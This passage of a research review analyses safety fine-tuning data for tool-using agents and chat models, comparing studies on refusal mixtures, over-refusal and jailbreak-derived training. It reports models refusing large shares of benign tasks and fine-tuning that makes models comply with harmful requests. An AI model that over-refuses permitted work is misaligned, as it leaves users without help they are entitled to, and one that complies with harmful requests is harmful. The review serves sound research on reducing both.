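| Ministral-8B | 68.7% → 66.8% | 0% → 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3% → 66.3% | 0% → 7.4% |
| Functionary | 52.0% → 51.5% | 0.6% → 19.3% |

With only 176 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. AgentAlign's benign trajectories may have taught Qwen and Functionary to work through a task step by step, which prompting can also achieve. On this benchmark, training on the whole mixture probably lowers success on ordinary tasks by a few points at most.

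With the refusal prompt added, the trained models were more cautious but also refused many benign tasks. Qwen refused 97.2% of harmful tasks and 29.0% of benign ones, and its benign score fell to 49.5%, below that of the original model. Ministral and Functionary refused 18.2% and 23.9% of benign tasks.

### What each part of the mixture contributes

Zhang and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out one part of the data each time. Without the harmful requests and their refusals, the model's harm score returned almost to its original level. The benign trajectories alone did not produce the safety improvement, so most of it came from the refusals.

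Without the benign requests, the model's benign score fell from 64.2% to about 35%, below the original model's 53.4%. It also refused more benign tasks. Removing the public examples from ToolACE and Glaive had little effect on task scores but moderately increased refusals of both harmful and benign requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower proportion of benign data.

They also found in preliminary runs that too many training steps made the models refuse legitimate requests, which they describe as overfitting to the safety examples. They recommend training for about one epoch (one pass through the data) and comparing checkpoints saved along the way. Training longer on the same mixture could therefore produce a much more cautious agent.

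### A collapse on longer tasks

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) mainly study how an agent's safety changes during a conversation, and they found that agents act more safely after completing a few ordinary tasks. As a comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AgentAlign's 18,749 examples for one epoch. The model became much safer, but its scores on two tool-use tests fell sharply.

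| Test | Original Qwen3-4B | After training on AgentAlign |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Multi-Turn | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| API-Bank | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The BFCL test has 200 tasks in simulated environments that track every change, and a task counts as a success only if the environment ends in the correct state. After fine-tuning, the model's successes fell from 128 to 34. The API-Bank test has 207 tasks using 48 working tools, and its score depends on whether the model's calls and their inputs match the reference answers. Having the fine-tuned model complete 20 ordinary tasks beforehand, a kind of warm-up the paper recommends, did not restore its scores, which were then 14.0% on BFCL and 60.2% on API-Bank.

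Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. They attribute the conflict with AgentAlign's results to the choice of test, because they consider AgentHarm's benign tasks less demanding and less realistic than tasks that require an exact sequence of calls.

### Why the two results differ

Avoiding tool calls can't be the whole explanation, because the model still made the correct calls on almost 65% of API-Bank tasks, even though Sun and colleagues write that it "largely stops making tool calls". Their tables report accuracy and do not separate refusals from wrong calls, missing calls or tasks abandoned halfway.

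The larger fall on BFCL could come partly from errors adding up over a long task. If a BFCL task were as hard as three API-Bank tasks in a row, and success on each were independent, the original model would succeed about 0.856³ = 63% of the time, close to its actual 64%. The fine-tuned model would succeed about 0.648³ = 27% of the time. This rough calculation accounts for most of the fall, but the fine-tuned model actually scored 17%, so it probably has some further difficulty with multi-turn tasks.

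#### The difficulty of the tests

AgentHarm's benign tasks were hard enough to reveal a collapse in performance. Zhang and colleagues report both the average score and the share of benign tasks that earned full marks. After training, this share stayed at 35.8% for Ministral and rose from 16.5% to 36.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 21.0% to 27.3% for Functionary. All three models started high enough for a large drop to show, so partial credit was not hiding a large loss, at least for these models.

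The tests may instead measure different skills. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the user makes several requests in one conversation, and later requests can depend on what the agent has already changed. AgentAlign's conversations each contain a single request. A model trained on them could learn to stop after the first result, or lose track of later instructions, and still do well on AgentHarm's single-request tasks.

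#### The model and the training recipe

Qwen3-4B was already good at multi-turn tool use, so it had more room to get worse. Qwen2.5-7B and Functionary started with low benign scores and could learn from the trajectories written by Mistral Large. Fine-tuning makes a model act more like its training examples, even when they are worse than what the model would have done on its own.

Sun and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while Zhang and colleagues used LoRA for Ministral and Qwen2.5 and a memory-saving variant of LoRA for Functionary. Restricting the update this way may have protected more of the models' earlier abilities.

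A software problem is also possible. Zhang and colleagues had to modify their training software for Qwen2.5 to handle the dataset's multi-step and parallel tool calls. If training software converted these conversations incorrectly, the model would learn malformed sequences of calls, which would hurt it most on long tasks. Nothing in the paper by Sun and colleagues indicates that this happened, but reading the failed BFCL attempts would quickly show whether it did.

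#### Imitating another model's way of working

The benign trajectories may have caused the damage. They make up 74% of AgentAlign's examples and probably an even larger share of its tokens, so most of the training teaches the model to copy the tool calls in Mistral Large's outputs and the public datasets. A model that already called tools well in its own way could get worse at ordinary tasks without learning to refuse anything.

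Research on chat models makes this explanation plausible. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, studied the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. They attribute part of this loss to training on responses written by people or other models, which contain patterns of reasoning that the model would not produce itself. They attribute another part to training on fixed responses in general, even ones the same model wrote earlier.

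To test the second cause, Fu and colleagues made a frozen copy of a model and gave it an extra instruction, for example to refuse harmful requests. The model in training wrote its own responses without the instruction, and at each token, training moved its probabilities toward those of the instructed copy. Across five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on fixed responses, whether those came from a larger model or the same model. The largest gains were 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 for a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

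Fu and colleagues' measurements also suggest why fixed examples are wasteful. On 500 harmful requests, the safety instruction changed the model's predictions most in the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after the first 30. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so it also changes many predictions that have little to do with the decision to refuse. But they did not study agents, and a refusal that comes partway through a task would not fit this pattern.

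*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a closer comparison because it studies tool-using agents that learn from their own attempts. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.3 on BFCL after safety training, against 95.3 without it. The same passage also gives the untrained model's score as 70.3, so the size of the loss is unclear. A small loss would fit the imitation explanation, but the method differs from supervised fine-tuning in too many other ways to settle the question.

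#### The missing control

A direct test of whether the refusals lower the BFCL score would be to train Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign's 13,793 benign examples alone, using Sun and colleagues' recipe and number of training steps, and run BFCL and API-Bank. If the BFCL score still fell to around 17%, the refusals would not be the cause. If it stayed near 64%, the refusals, or their combination with the benign data, would be the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 without the harmful requests, but evaluated that model on AgentHarm.

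Two tests would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Running AgentAlign's original three models on BFCL would show whether they suffered a loss in performance that AgentHarm didn't detect. Training Qwen3-4B with LoRA would show how much the result depends on updating all the weights. Without such tests, the fall from 64% to 17% is good evidence that this dataset can ruin a capable agent, but not that learning to refuse was the cause. The emphasis on imitation is an inference from the two designs and the chat research, and Sun and colleagues do not propose it.

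### ToolSafety's result with a control

Xie and colleagues included a version of this control. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 200,000 ordinary tool-use examples, and other copies on the same examples plus about 14,000 from ToolSafety. They also trained copies with ToolAlign as the safety data. They trained every model for two epochs, updating all weights.

| Model and training data | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn | Correctly made no call |
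|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary data only | 44.5% | 9.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama, with ToolSafety | 43.7% | 11.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama, with ToolAlign | 40.3% | 6.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, ordinary data only | 44.4% | 9.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen, with ToolSafety | 43.6% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, with ToolAlign | 43.8% | 9.5% | 77.1% |

Adding ToolSafety lowered each model's overall score by about 0.8 points. The two ToolSafety models scored about 45% on AgentHarm's benign tasks, close to comparable tool-using models. With ToolSafety, Llama refused 76.1% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, up from 10.8% for the copy trained on ordinary data alone, and Qwen refused 86.9%, up from 18.2%. Both versions of each model were trained on the same ordinary examples, so comparing them gives better evidence of the safety data's effect than comparing with the original models would.

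The last column of the table covers requests that none of the available functions suits, so the right response is to make no call. ToolSafety lowered this score by 3.6 points for Llama and 5.4 for Qwen, which means that the models called unsuitable functions more often. This is also evidence that safety training did not teach the models to avoid tools in general, since that should have raised the score.

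The choice of safety data mattered more for Llama than for Qwen. ToolAlign lowered Llama's overall score by 4.2 points, about five times as much as ToolSafety did, but lowered Qwen's by only 0.6. Xie and colleagues give no breakdown that explains the difference. ToolAlign's repetitive requests and poorly matched tool results may have contributed.

This experiment can't rule out a collapse like the 47-point drop that Sun and colleagues saw, because both control models completed only 9% of the multi-turn tasks and so could fall by at most 9 points. ToolSafety also made up a much smaller share of its training mixture (about 7% of examples) than refusals did in AgentAlign (about 26%). The BFCL result suggests that the safety data slightly lowers success on short function-calling tasks, but its effect on long tasks remains unknown for agents that are good at them.

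### Why agents refuse legitimate requests

Even if average success on ordinary tasks drops only modestly, over-refusal can make an agent frustrating to use. Functionary refused one in eight of AgentHarm's benign tasks after training. The clearest evidence about the causes of over-refusal comes from 2026 studies of chat models, because training data is easier to vary for chat models than for agents.

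*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless parts of harmful training requests. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the harmless idea of creating a video. If every training request with these features ends in a refusal, the model may learn to associate them with refusing.

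Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm but keep the harmless parts. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then tested a version of Llama 3 8B with most of its tendency to refuse removed. It refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Adding ordinary instructions, weighted four times as heavily as the refusals, reduced this only to 71.4%. As the researchers made the rewrites less and less similar to the harmful originals, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

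### Benign examples that resemble the harmful ones

The obvious response is to train on harmless rewrites with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 such examples with training on about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used chat dataset. Both training sets included the same harmful requests and refusals. The table shows the results for the Llama model.

| Measure | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
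|---|---|---|---|
| Refused everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples were far more effective despite their small number, but they left the model less safe than the general examples did. Even with them, the model still refused most of the harmless requests that looked harmful. The measurements relied on searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount unusual answers.

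The two benign datasets differed in size and subject as well as in similarity, but a separate comparison supports Xue and colleagues' claim that similarity matters. When they replaced the matched examples with versions less like the harmful requests, refusal of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%. Even rewrites of the same requests worked less well once they had lost some of the original details.

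Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on ordinary Llama models with their safety training intact. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play or other disguises to get a model to answer a harmful request. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model and kept the prompts that succeeded in some samples but failed in others. They then fine-tuned the model on one of its own safe responses to each of these prompts.

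Safety improved, but over-refusal became severe. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, depending on the test and the selection of training prompts. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Gupta and colleagues also trained each model on an equal number of ordinary benign prompts, which raised refusal by at most 10 percentage points, so fine-tuning in general could not explain the jump.

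They then alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, each with a helpful response. Refusal of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one. On the hardest safety test, the attack success rate rose by about 2 to 6 points but stayed well below the original models' rate. As in Xue and colleagues' experiment, the added examples reduced over-refusal without restoring the original behaviour.

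López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, report a more encouraging result for a narrower task. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual political questions. They turned each harmful request into a pair of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one benign. When the training data included these pairs, the model refused 4.2% of the benign requests in a separate set of 1,539 pairs, down from 32.9%. It also refused slightly fewer of the harmful requests, 87.7%, down from 91.9%.

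AgentAlign's matched and borderline benign requests already apply a version of this idea, which may be why its models refused only 3% to 13% of AgentHarm's benign tasks. Its ablation also gives the idea some support, since removing AgentAlign's own benign requests badly damaged the model, while removing the public tool-use examples did little harm. But there were more than twice as many of AgentAlign's own requests as public examples, which could explain some of the difference.

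For the office assistant, it would be useful to pair the request for a fake security notice with a request for a genuine one. Both would involve the employee list, the email tool and a warning about passwords, but the genuine notice would tell staff never to share them. A benign request to look up the weather would barely help the model tell the two notices apart.

### Training on the model's own responses

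López-Ávila and colleagues also tested where the benign responses should come from. One mixture used responses from SafeChain, a public dataset written by a larger model. Another used Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same prompts, after a separate classifier checked that they were not refusals. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of these prompts after training on SafeChain's responses and 5.2% after training on its own.

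The improvement was larger in a version of the experiment that reused general refusals for harmful prompts the model had failed to refuse. Over-refusal fell from 25.2% to 4.4%, though the change also made the model slightly less safe. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets were not perfectly matched. They also used a special loss for the benign examples that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, so ordinary fine-tuning might give a different result.

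A model can also write its own refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that instructs a reasoning model to refuse harmful prompts, then trains it on the responses that a safety classifier accepts. The model also writes the responses to benign prompts. In the published results for Qwen3-8B, cited by López-Ávila and colleagues, the average rate of unsafe responses over three tests fell from 26.0% to about 5.6%, and the trained model refused only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts.

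Training a model on its own safe responses is not enough to prevent it from refusing harmless requests. In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, models trained this way refused up to 94% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts until the team added benign examples in the same style. The source of the responses affects how much of the model's normal behaviour changes, but the model still needs benign examples that resemble the harmful ones to learn when not to refuse.

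Developers could apply the same approach to agents by having the model they are about to train attempt AgentAlign's benign requests in the simulated environment and keeping the successful trajectories. This might preserve Qwen3-4B's existing way of using tools, but it would suit weaker models less well. Qwen2.5-7B earned full marks on only 16.5% of AgentHarm's benign tasks before training, so it would produce few good trajectories and would miss what it could have learned from Mistral Large.

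## How much safety data is needed?

In experiments with about 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples produced most of the safety gain. The result also depends on which safety examples a developer picks and what else is in the mixture, so this range is not a general rule.

### Counting the safety share

Long agent trajectories widen the gap between a safety share counted in examples and one counted in tokens. Take an invented mixture of 20,000 completed tasks with 1,500 agent-written tokens each and 1,000 refusals with 60 tokens each:

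$$\text{share of examples} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 20{,}000} \approx 4.8\%, \qquad \text{share of tokens} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 60}{1{,}000 \times 60 + 20{,}000 \times 1{,}500} \approx 0.2\%$$

The refusals' weight in training depends on how the software averages the loss. If it averages over all agent-written tokens, the refusals have 0.2% of the weight. If it averages within each example first and then across examples, every example counts equally and the refusals have 4.8%. Each refusal token then has 25 times the weight of a task token, because the agent writes 60 tokens in a refusal example and 1,500 in a task example.

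Some training runs fall between the two. Software processes examples in small batches, and it may average over the tokens in each batch and then weight all batches equally. In that case, a refusal counts for more in a batch of short examples than in a batch of long ones. Two developers could report the same safety share but weight their refusals differently, by a factor of up to 24.

Agent data can also be measured in steps, a third possible unit, because a trajectory of ten actions can enter training as ten pairs of a situation and the next action. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), 270 safe trajectories yield 2,673 such pairs, or about ten each. The safe trajectories were longer than unsafe ones for the same tasks because the agent that produced them also followed a safety policy. Equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories would therefore contain more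 safe steps than unsafe. Immediate refusals lower the share of safe steps because each is only one step long.

Even a correct token count is a poor guide to how much a model learns about refusing, because some tokens matter far more than others. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a chat model with the same model before safety training. They picked out 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "provide", that the chat model was more likely to use when answering harmful questions. When they raised the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, its rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens instead gave a rate of 35%. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the altered model would still answer ordinary ones.

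If the first few words of a response largely determine whether the model refuses, a developer gains little by making refusals longer. Lengthening the 60-token refusals in the hypothetical mixture to 600 tokens would raise their token share from 0.2% to 2%, but most of the added tokens would come after those first few words.

### ToolSafety's experiment with different amounts

Xie and colleagues varied the amount of safety data used to train a tool-using model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 ordinary tool-use examples plus 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from ToolSafety, then tested each model on AgentHarm.

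The benign score stayed almost the same up to about 1,000 safety examples and then began to fall. At 1,000, the harm score had fallen to 8.61%, but the model refused 26 of the 176 benign tasks (14.77%). Xie and colleagues then made both parts of this mixture ten times larger. The table adds their two main Llama models for comparison.

| Ordinary examples | Safety examples | Ratio | Harm score | Benign tasks refused |
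|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | – | 36.42% | – |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 20:1 | 8.61% | 14.77% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 20:1 | 5.01% | 2.27% |
| 200,000 | 14,290 | 14:1 | 5.07% | – |

Of the two models trained on 20:1 mixtures, the one with the larger mixture refused 4 benign tasks and the other refused 26, so the ratio alone can't determine how cautious a model becomes. Xie and colleagues suggest that 20,000 ordinary examples were too few for the model to learn to use tools properly, so it refused tasks it should have attempted. A larger ordinary set would also contain more legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, and training on such requests reduces over-refusal in chat models.

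But the larger mixture also had ten times as many safety examples, and the same number of passes through it would take ten times as many training steps. A run with 200,000 ordinary examples and only 1,000 safety examples would help separate these explanations. The number of safety examples would matter more than their share if the harm score stayed below 10%, and less if the score rose back toward 36%.

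The fall in the harm score from 8.61% to 5.01% is less convincing than the fall in over-refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, the model trained on all of ToolSafety has a harm score of 5.07% in one test and 7.82% in another, though its refusal rate is 76.14% in both. Different sampling settings may explain this gap, which is almost as large as the apparent benefit of ten times more data. In the last two rows of the table, adding 4,290 examples to the first 10,000 brought no improvement, which suggests that safety had already levelled off.

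### The advice of 20 to 1

Xie and colleagues conclude that developers should use "a ratio of 20:1 or lower" between ordinary and safety data. The wording is ambiguous, because 10:1 is a lower ratio than 20:1 but means twice as much safety data. They had just warned about over-refusal, so they probably meant that safety data should be at most one part in twenty. The training data for their main models exceeds that limit, with one part in fourteen.

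On either reading, the evidence for 20:1 as a boundary is weak. Models trained on two mixtures with that ratio refused 15% and 2% of benign tasks. The ratio is a reasonable first guess for a developer with a large set of short function-calling examples. It is harder to apply to agents with long trajectories, because it counts examples regardless of length. The paper reports that ToolSafety's text inputs average 271 tokens, but the loss is computed on the responses.

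Other agent developers have used much larger shares. Refusals make up 26% of the examples in AgentAlign. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained on 2,199 ordinary trajectories and 460 (17% of the total) in which the agent avoids a risk and finishes the task. Neither figure shows that this much safety data was necessary.

### Repeated runs on chat models

The best measurements of the effect of quantity come from chat models. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from the set of about 2,500 that Bianchi and colleagues created. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to attack prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large chat safety test. The ranges are confidence intervals over repeated runs.

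| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Refusals only, balanced across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
| 350 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 9.8% ± 1.0 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

With random selection, going from 50 to 250 examples lowered the rate by 36 points, but going from 250 to 1,000 lowered it by only 7 more. Careful selection helped most when examples were scarce, lowering the rate by a further 7 points at 150 examples but by less than one point at 1,000. Pham and colleagues also warn that too many safety examples made their models reject harmless queries, as Bianchi and colleagues had found.

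The amount of added data also seems to differ between the paper's abstract and its tables. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% additional training data. The matching result in the tables seems to be a fall in the harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

Bianchi and colleagues, Pham and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all found large gains with 500 to 1,000 safety examples. Because all three teams used 20,000 ordinary examples, the results can't show whether a model needs about 1,000 safety examples or whether safety examples must make up about 5% of the data. The first two teams also used the same safety data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

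### When a small amount helps and more makes things worse

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of safety data can matter more than the amount. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples at random from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts after fine-tuning.

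| Model | Task data only | With random Aegis examples | With random BeaverTails examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% |

Adding 1% safety data to the mathematics dataset GSM8K, which has 7,168 training problems, means adding about 72 examples. When these came from Aegis, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.0% to 5.4%, but when they came from BeaverTails, it rose to 67.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. An answer that gives harmful help teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, even in a dataset built for safety research. Accuracy on the seven tasks generally changed by no more than about 2%.

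Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of safety data in the GSM8K mixture. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of unsafe answers again. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the limited range of harms in the examples. Over-refusal generally rose as safety improved, so a developer who keeps adding safety data may eventually increase over-refusal without making the model safer.

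Longer safety responses did not help either. When Zhang and colleagues selected the Aegis examples with the longest responses, which gave safety data a larger share of the tokens, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 53.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 7.5% for randomly selected examples. They attribute this to the importance of the first few tokens in a refusal. Another possible cause is that the longest responses include detailed answers to harmful questions, since refusals are usually short.

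The paper's own method prioritizes requests that the model currently handles badly. It compares the model's internal state after its own answer with its state after the reference refusal, then selects the examples with the largest difference. With 1% of BeaverTails examples chosen this way, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers was 13.7% instead of 59.2%. A simpler experiment, in which every example had the same one-sentence refusal, supports this approach. Requests that the model had previously answered unsafely improved its safety more than requests it already refused.

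#### Filtering safety data for an agent

Quality matters for agents too. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a model that judges whether a trajectory is safe. The developers used this model to filter training data for an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B. They generated 32,787 safety trajectories, kept the 28,705 that passed the filter, and added 50,000 ordinary tool-use trajectories, so safety data made up 36% of the mixture. In the table, AgentDojo and AgentDyn test resistance to planted instructions, and the figures show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

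| Training data | Harmful tasks refused (AgentHarm) | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Tasks completed (AgentDojo) | Tasks completed (AgentDyn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.4% | 57.5% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary trajectories only | 27.8% | 45.6% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| With all safety trajectories | 62.5% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| With filtered safety trajectories | 75.0% | 20.3% | 42.5% | 6.1% |

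Removing 12% of the safety trajectories raised the refusal rate by 12.5 points. Training on the ordinary trajectories alone roughly halved both completion rates on ordinary tasks, so much of the damage there occurred without any safety data. This drop fits the explanation that a capable model gets worse when it imitates another model's way of using tools.

The safety data then slightly raised completion on AgentDojo but cut it from 25.0% to 6.1% on AgentDyn. A developer who looked only at AgentDojo would have missed the drop. The comparison can't show whether a smaller share of safety data would have avoided the drop, because safety data made up either none or more than a third of each mixture.

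#### The form of the examples

Adding more safety data also doesn't fix a problem with the form of the responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares chat models trained on three kinds of safe response: a bare refusal, an explanation of why the request is harmful, and both together. Models trained on explanations alone refused the fewest harmless requests, even as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. Which benign examples are used can also matter more than how many, as Xue and colleagues found with their small matched set.

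### When the task data contains harmful examples

The ordinary data in all of these mixtures was meant to be benign. Wang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which 10% of the task data taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Their task data combined 4,500 examples of sorting news articles by topic with 500 harmful requests and compliant answers. They added 500 safe examples from a public dataset and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture.

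The safe examples offered little protection. The model gave unsafe answers to 84.5% of prompts in HarmBench, 46% in JailbreakBench and 15.7% in StrongREJECT, three chat safety tests, up from 9.5%, 3% and 0.3% for the original model. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples and no added safe ones, the rates were 87%, 51% and 81.5%. The comparison is rough because the task data differs, but it suggests that the safe examples helped only on StrongREJECT.

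A simple calculation shows why 500 examples can be plenty in one mixture and too few in another. Suppose a model can't tell a certain group of requests apart. In the training data, *r* of these requests lead to a refusal and *c* lead to compliance. If *p* is the probability that the model starts with a refusal, the choice between refusing and complying adds this amount to the loss:

$$-\,r\log p \;-\; c\log(1-p), \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad p = \frac{r}{r+c}$$

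If the mixture contains 500 refusals and 500 compliant answers to similar harmful requests, the best value of *p* is 50%, no matter how many news articles it also contains. If all the answers to harmful requests are refusals, *c* is zero and the best value of *p* is 100%, regardless of the number of ordinary tasks.

The ordinary tasks start to matter when the model confuses them with harmful ones. In the invented mixture of 20,000 tasks and 1,000 refusals, a model that could not tell the two apart would learn to refuse any given request with a probability of 4.8%. Real models fall between perfect separation and complete confusion, and training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The calculation still suggests a developer should compare the number of refusals with the number of compliant answers to similar requests, rather than with the size of the whole dataset.

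Such conflicts could arise for agents when a developer trains on records of real use. If the records include 300 cases in which an office assistant helped someone send fraudulent emails, removing those cases may help more than adding 300 refusals.

### Why a small amount can be enough

On this account, a few refusals will be enough only if the model can already distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu et al., 2026) found evidence that it can. The study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data was benign and included general instructions, programming, mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

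Weaker refusal could mean that a model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it does but complies anyway. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

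At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher more than 99.8% of the time, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two kinds of request, while the others kept 87%.

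These results suggest that safety examples may only need to restore the connection between recognising harm and refusing, rather than teach a fine-tuned model what harm is. That could take much less data. Cao and colleagues did not test this, and they don't claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal. Their probes' task was also easier than a deployed model's would be, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and the versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

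Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety at One Shot* that as little as one example can restore refusal. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then trained each model for ten passes on a single example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model briefly declines. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the harmful training and fell to 0% after training on the refusal. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%.

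An optimisation procedure selected the example from 256 candidates. The paper explains the example's effect by analysing the weight changes that refusal examples would produce. These changes lie mostly in a few shared directions, nearly opposite to those for harmful examples, so one refusal can push the model in much the same direction as hundreds.

The single refusal worked where Wang and colleagues' 500 safe examples failed, which fits the calculation above. The 500 examples competed with harmful ones in the same training run, whereas the refusal came afterward and had no competition.

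Agents may need more data than these chat results suggest. The probes and the single refusal both concern requests whose harm is visible in one message. In the office example with draft.txt, the harm appears only after the agent opens the file. Safety data for such cases may have to teach the model what to look for in tool results as well as when to refuse.

### How far to trust a single training run

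Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different results, because parts of training are random, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these random parts. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model, dataset and training method with three seeds. For a given model and dataset, the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, refusal counted as weakened with some seeds but not others.

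*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar spread. Five copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same data with different seeds, had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The median spread gives a rough standard for judging experiments with one run per setting. If results are normally distributed, a median spread of 5 points among three seeds implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chance alone would then make two single runs differ by more than about 9 points only 5% of the time.

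By this standard, ToolSafety's main result is reliable, since the harm score of 8.61% with 1,000 safety examples is 28 points below that of the model trained without any. Over-refusal fell 12.5 points, from 14.77% to 2.27%, when the mixture grew tenfold, and this is probably a real effect too. The harm score also fell by 3.6 points, but that could easily be chance, as could small differences between neighbouring amounts of safety data. The 12.5-point gain from filtering in *AgentDoG 1.5* meets the standard, but only narrowly.

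This standard comes from chat models trained without safety data, and some models vary far more than the median, as in the 26-point case. Safety data seems to reduce the variation. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the confidence interval for random selection shrank from ±3.7 points with 150 examples to ±0.9 with 1,000. Single runs are therefore least reliable with small amounts of safety data, where safety improves fastest and where a developer would look for the smallest sufficient amount.

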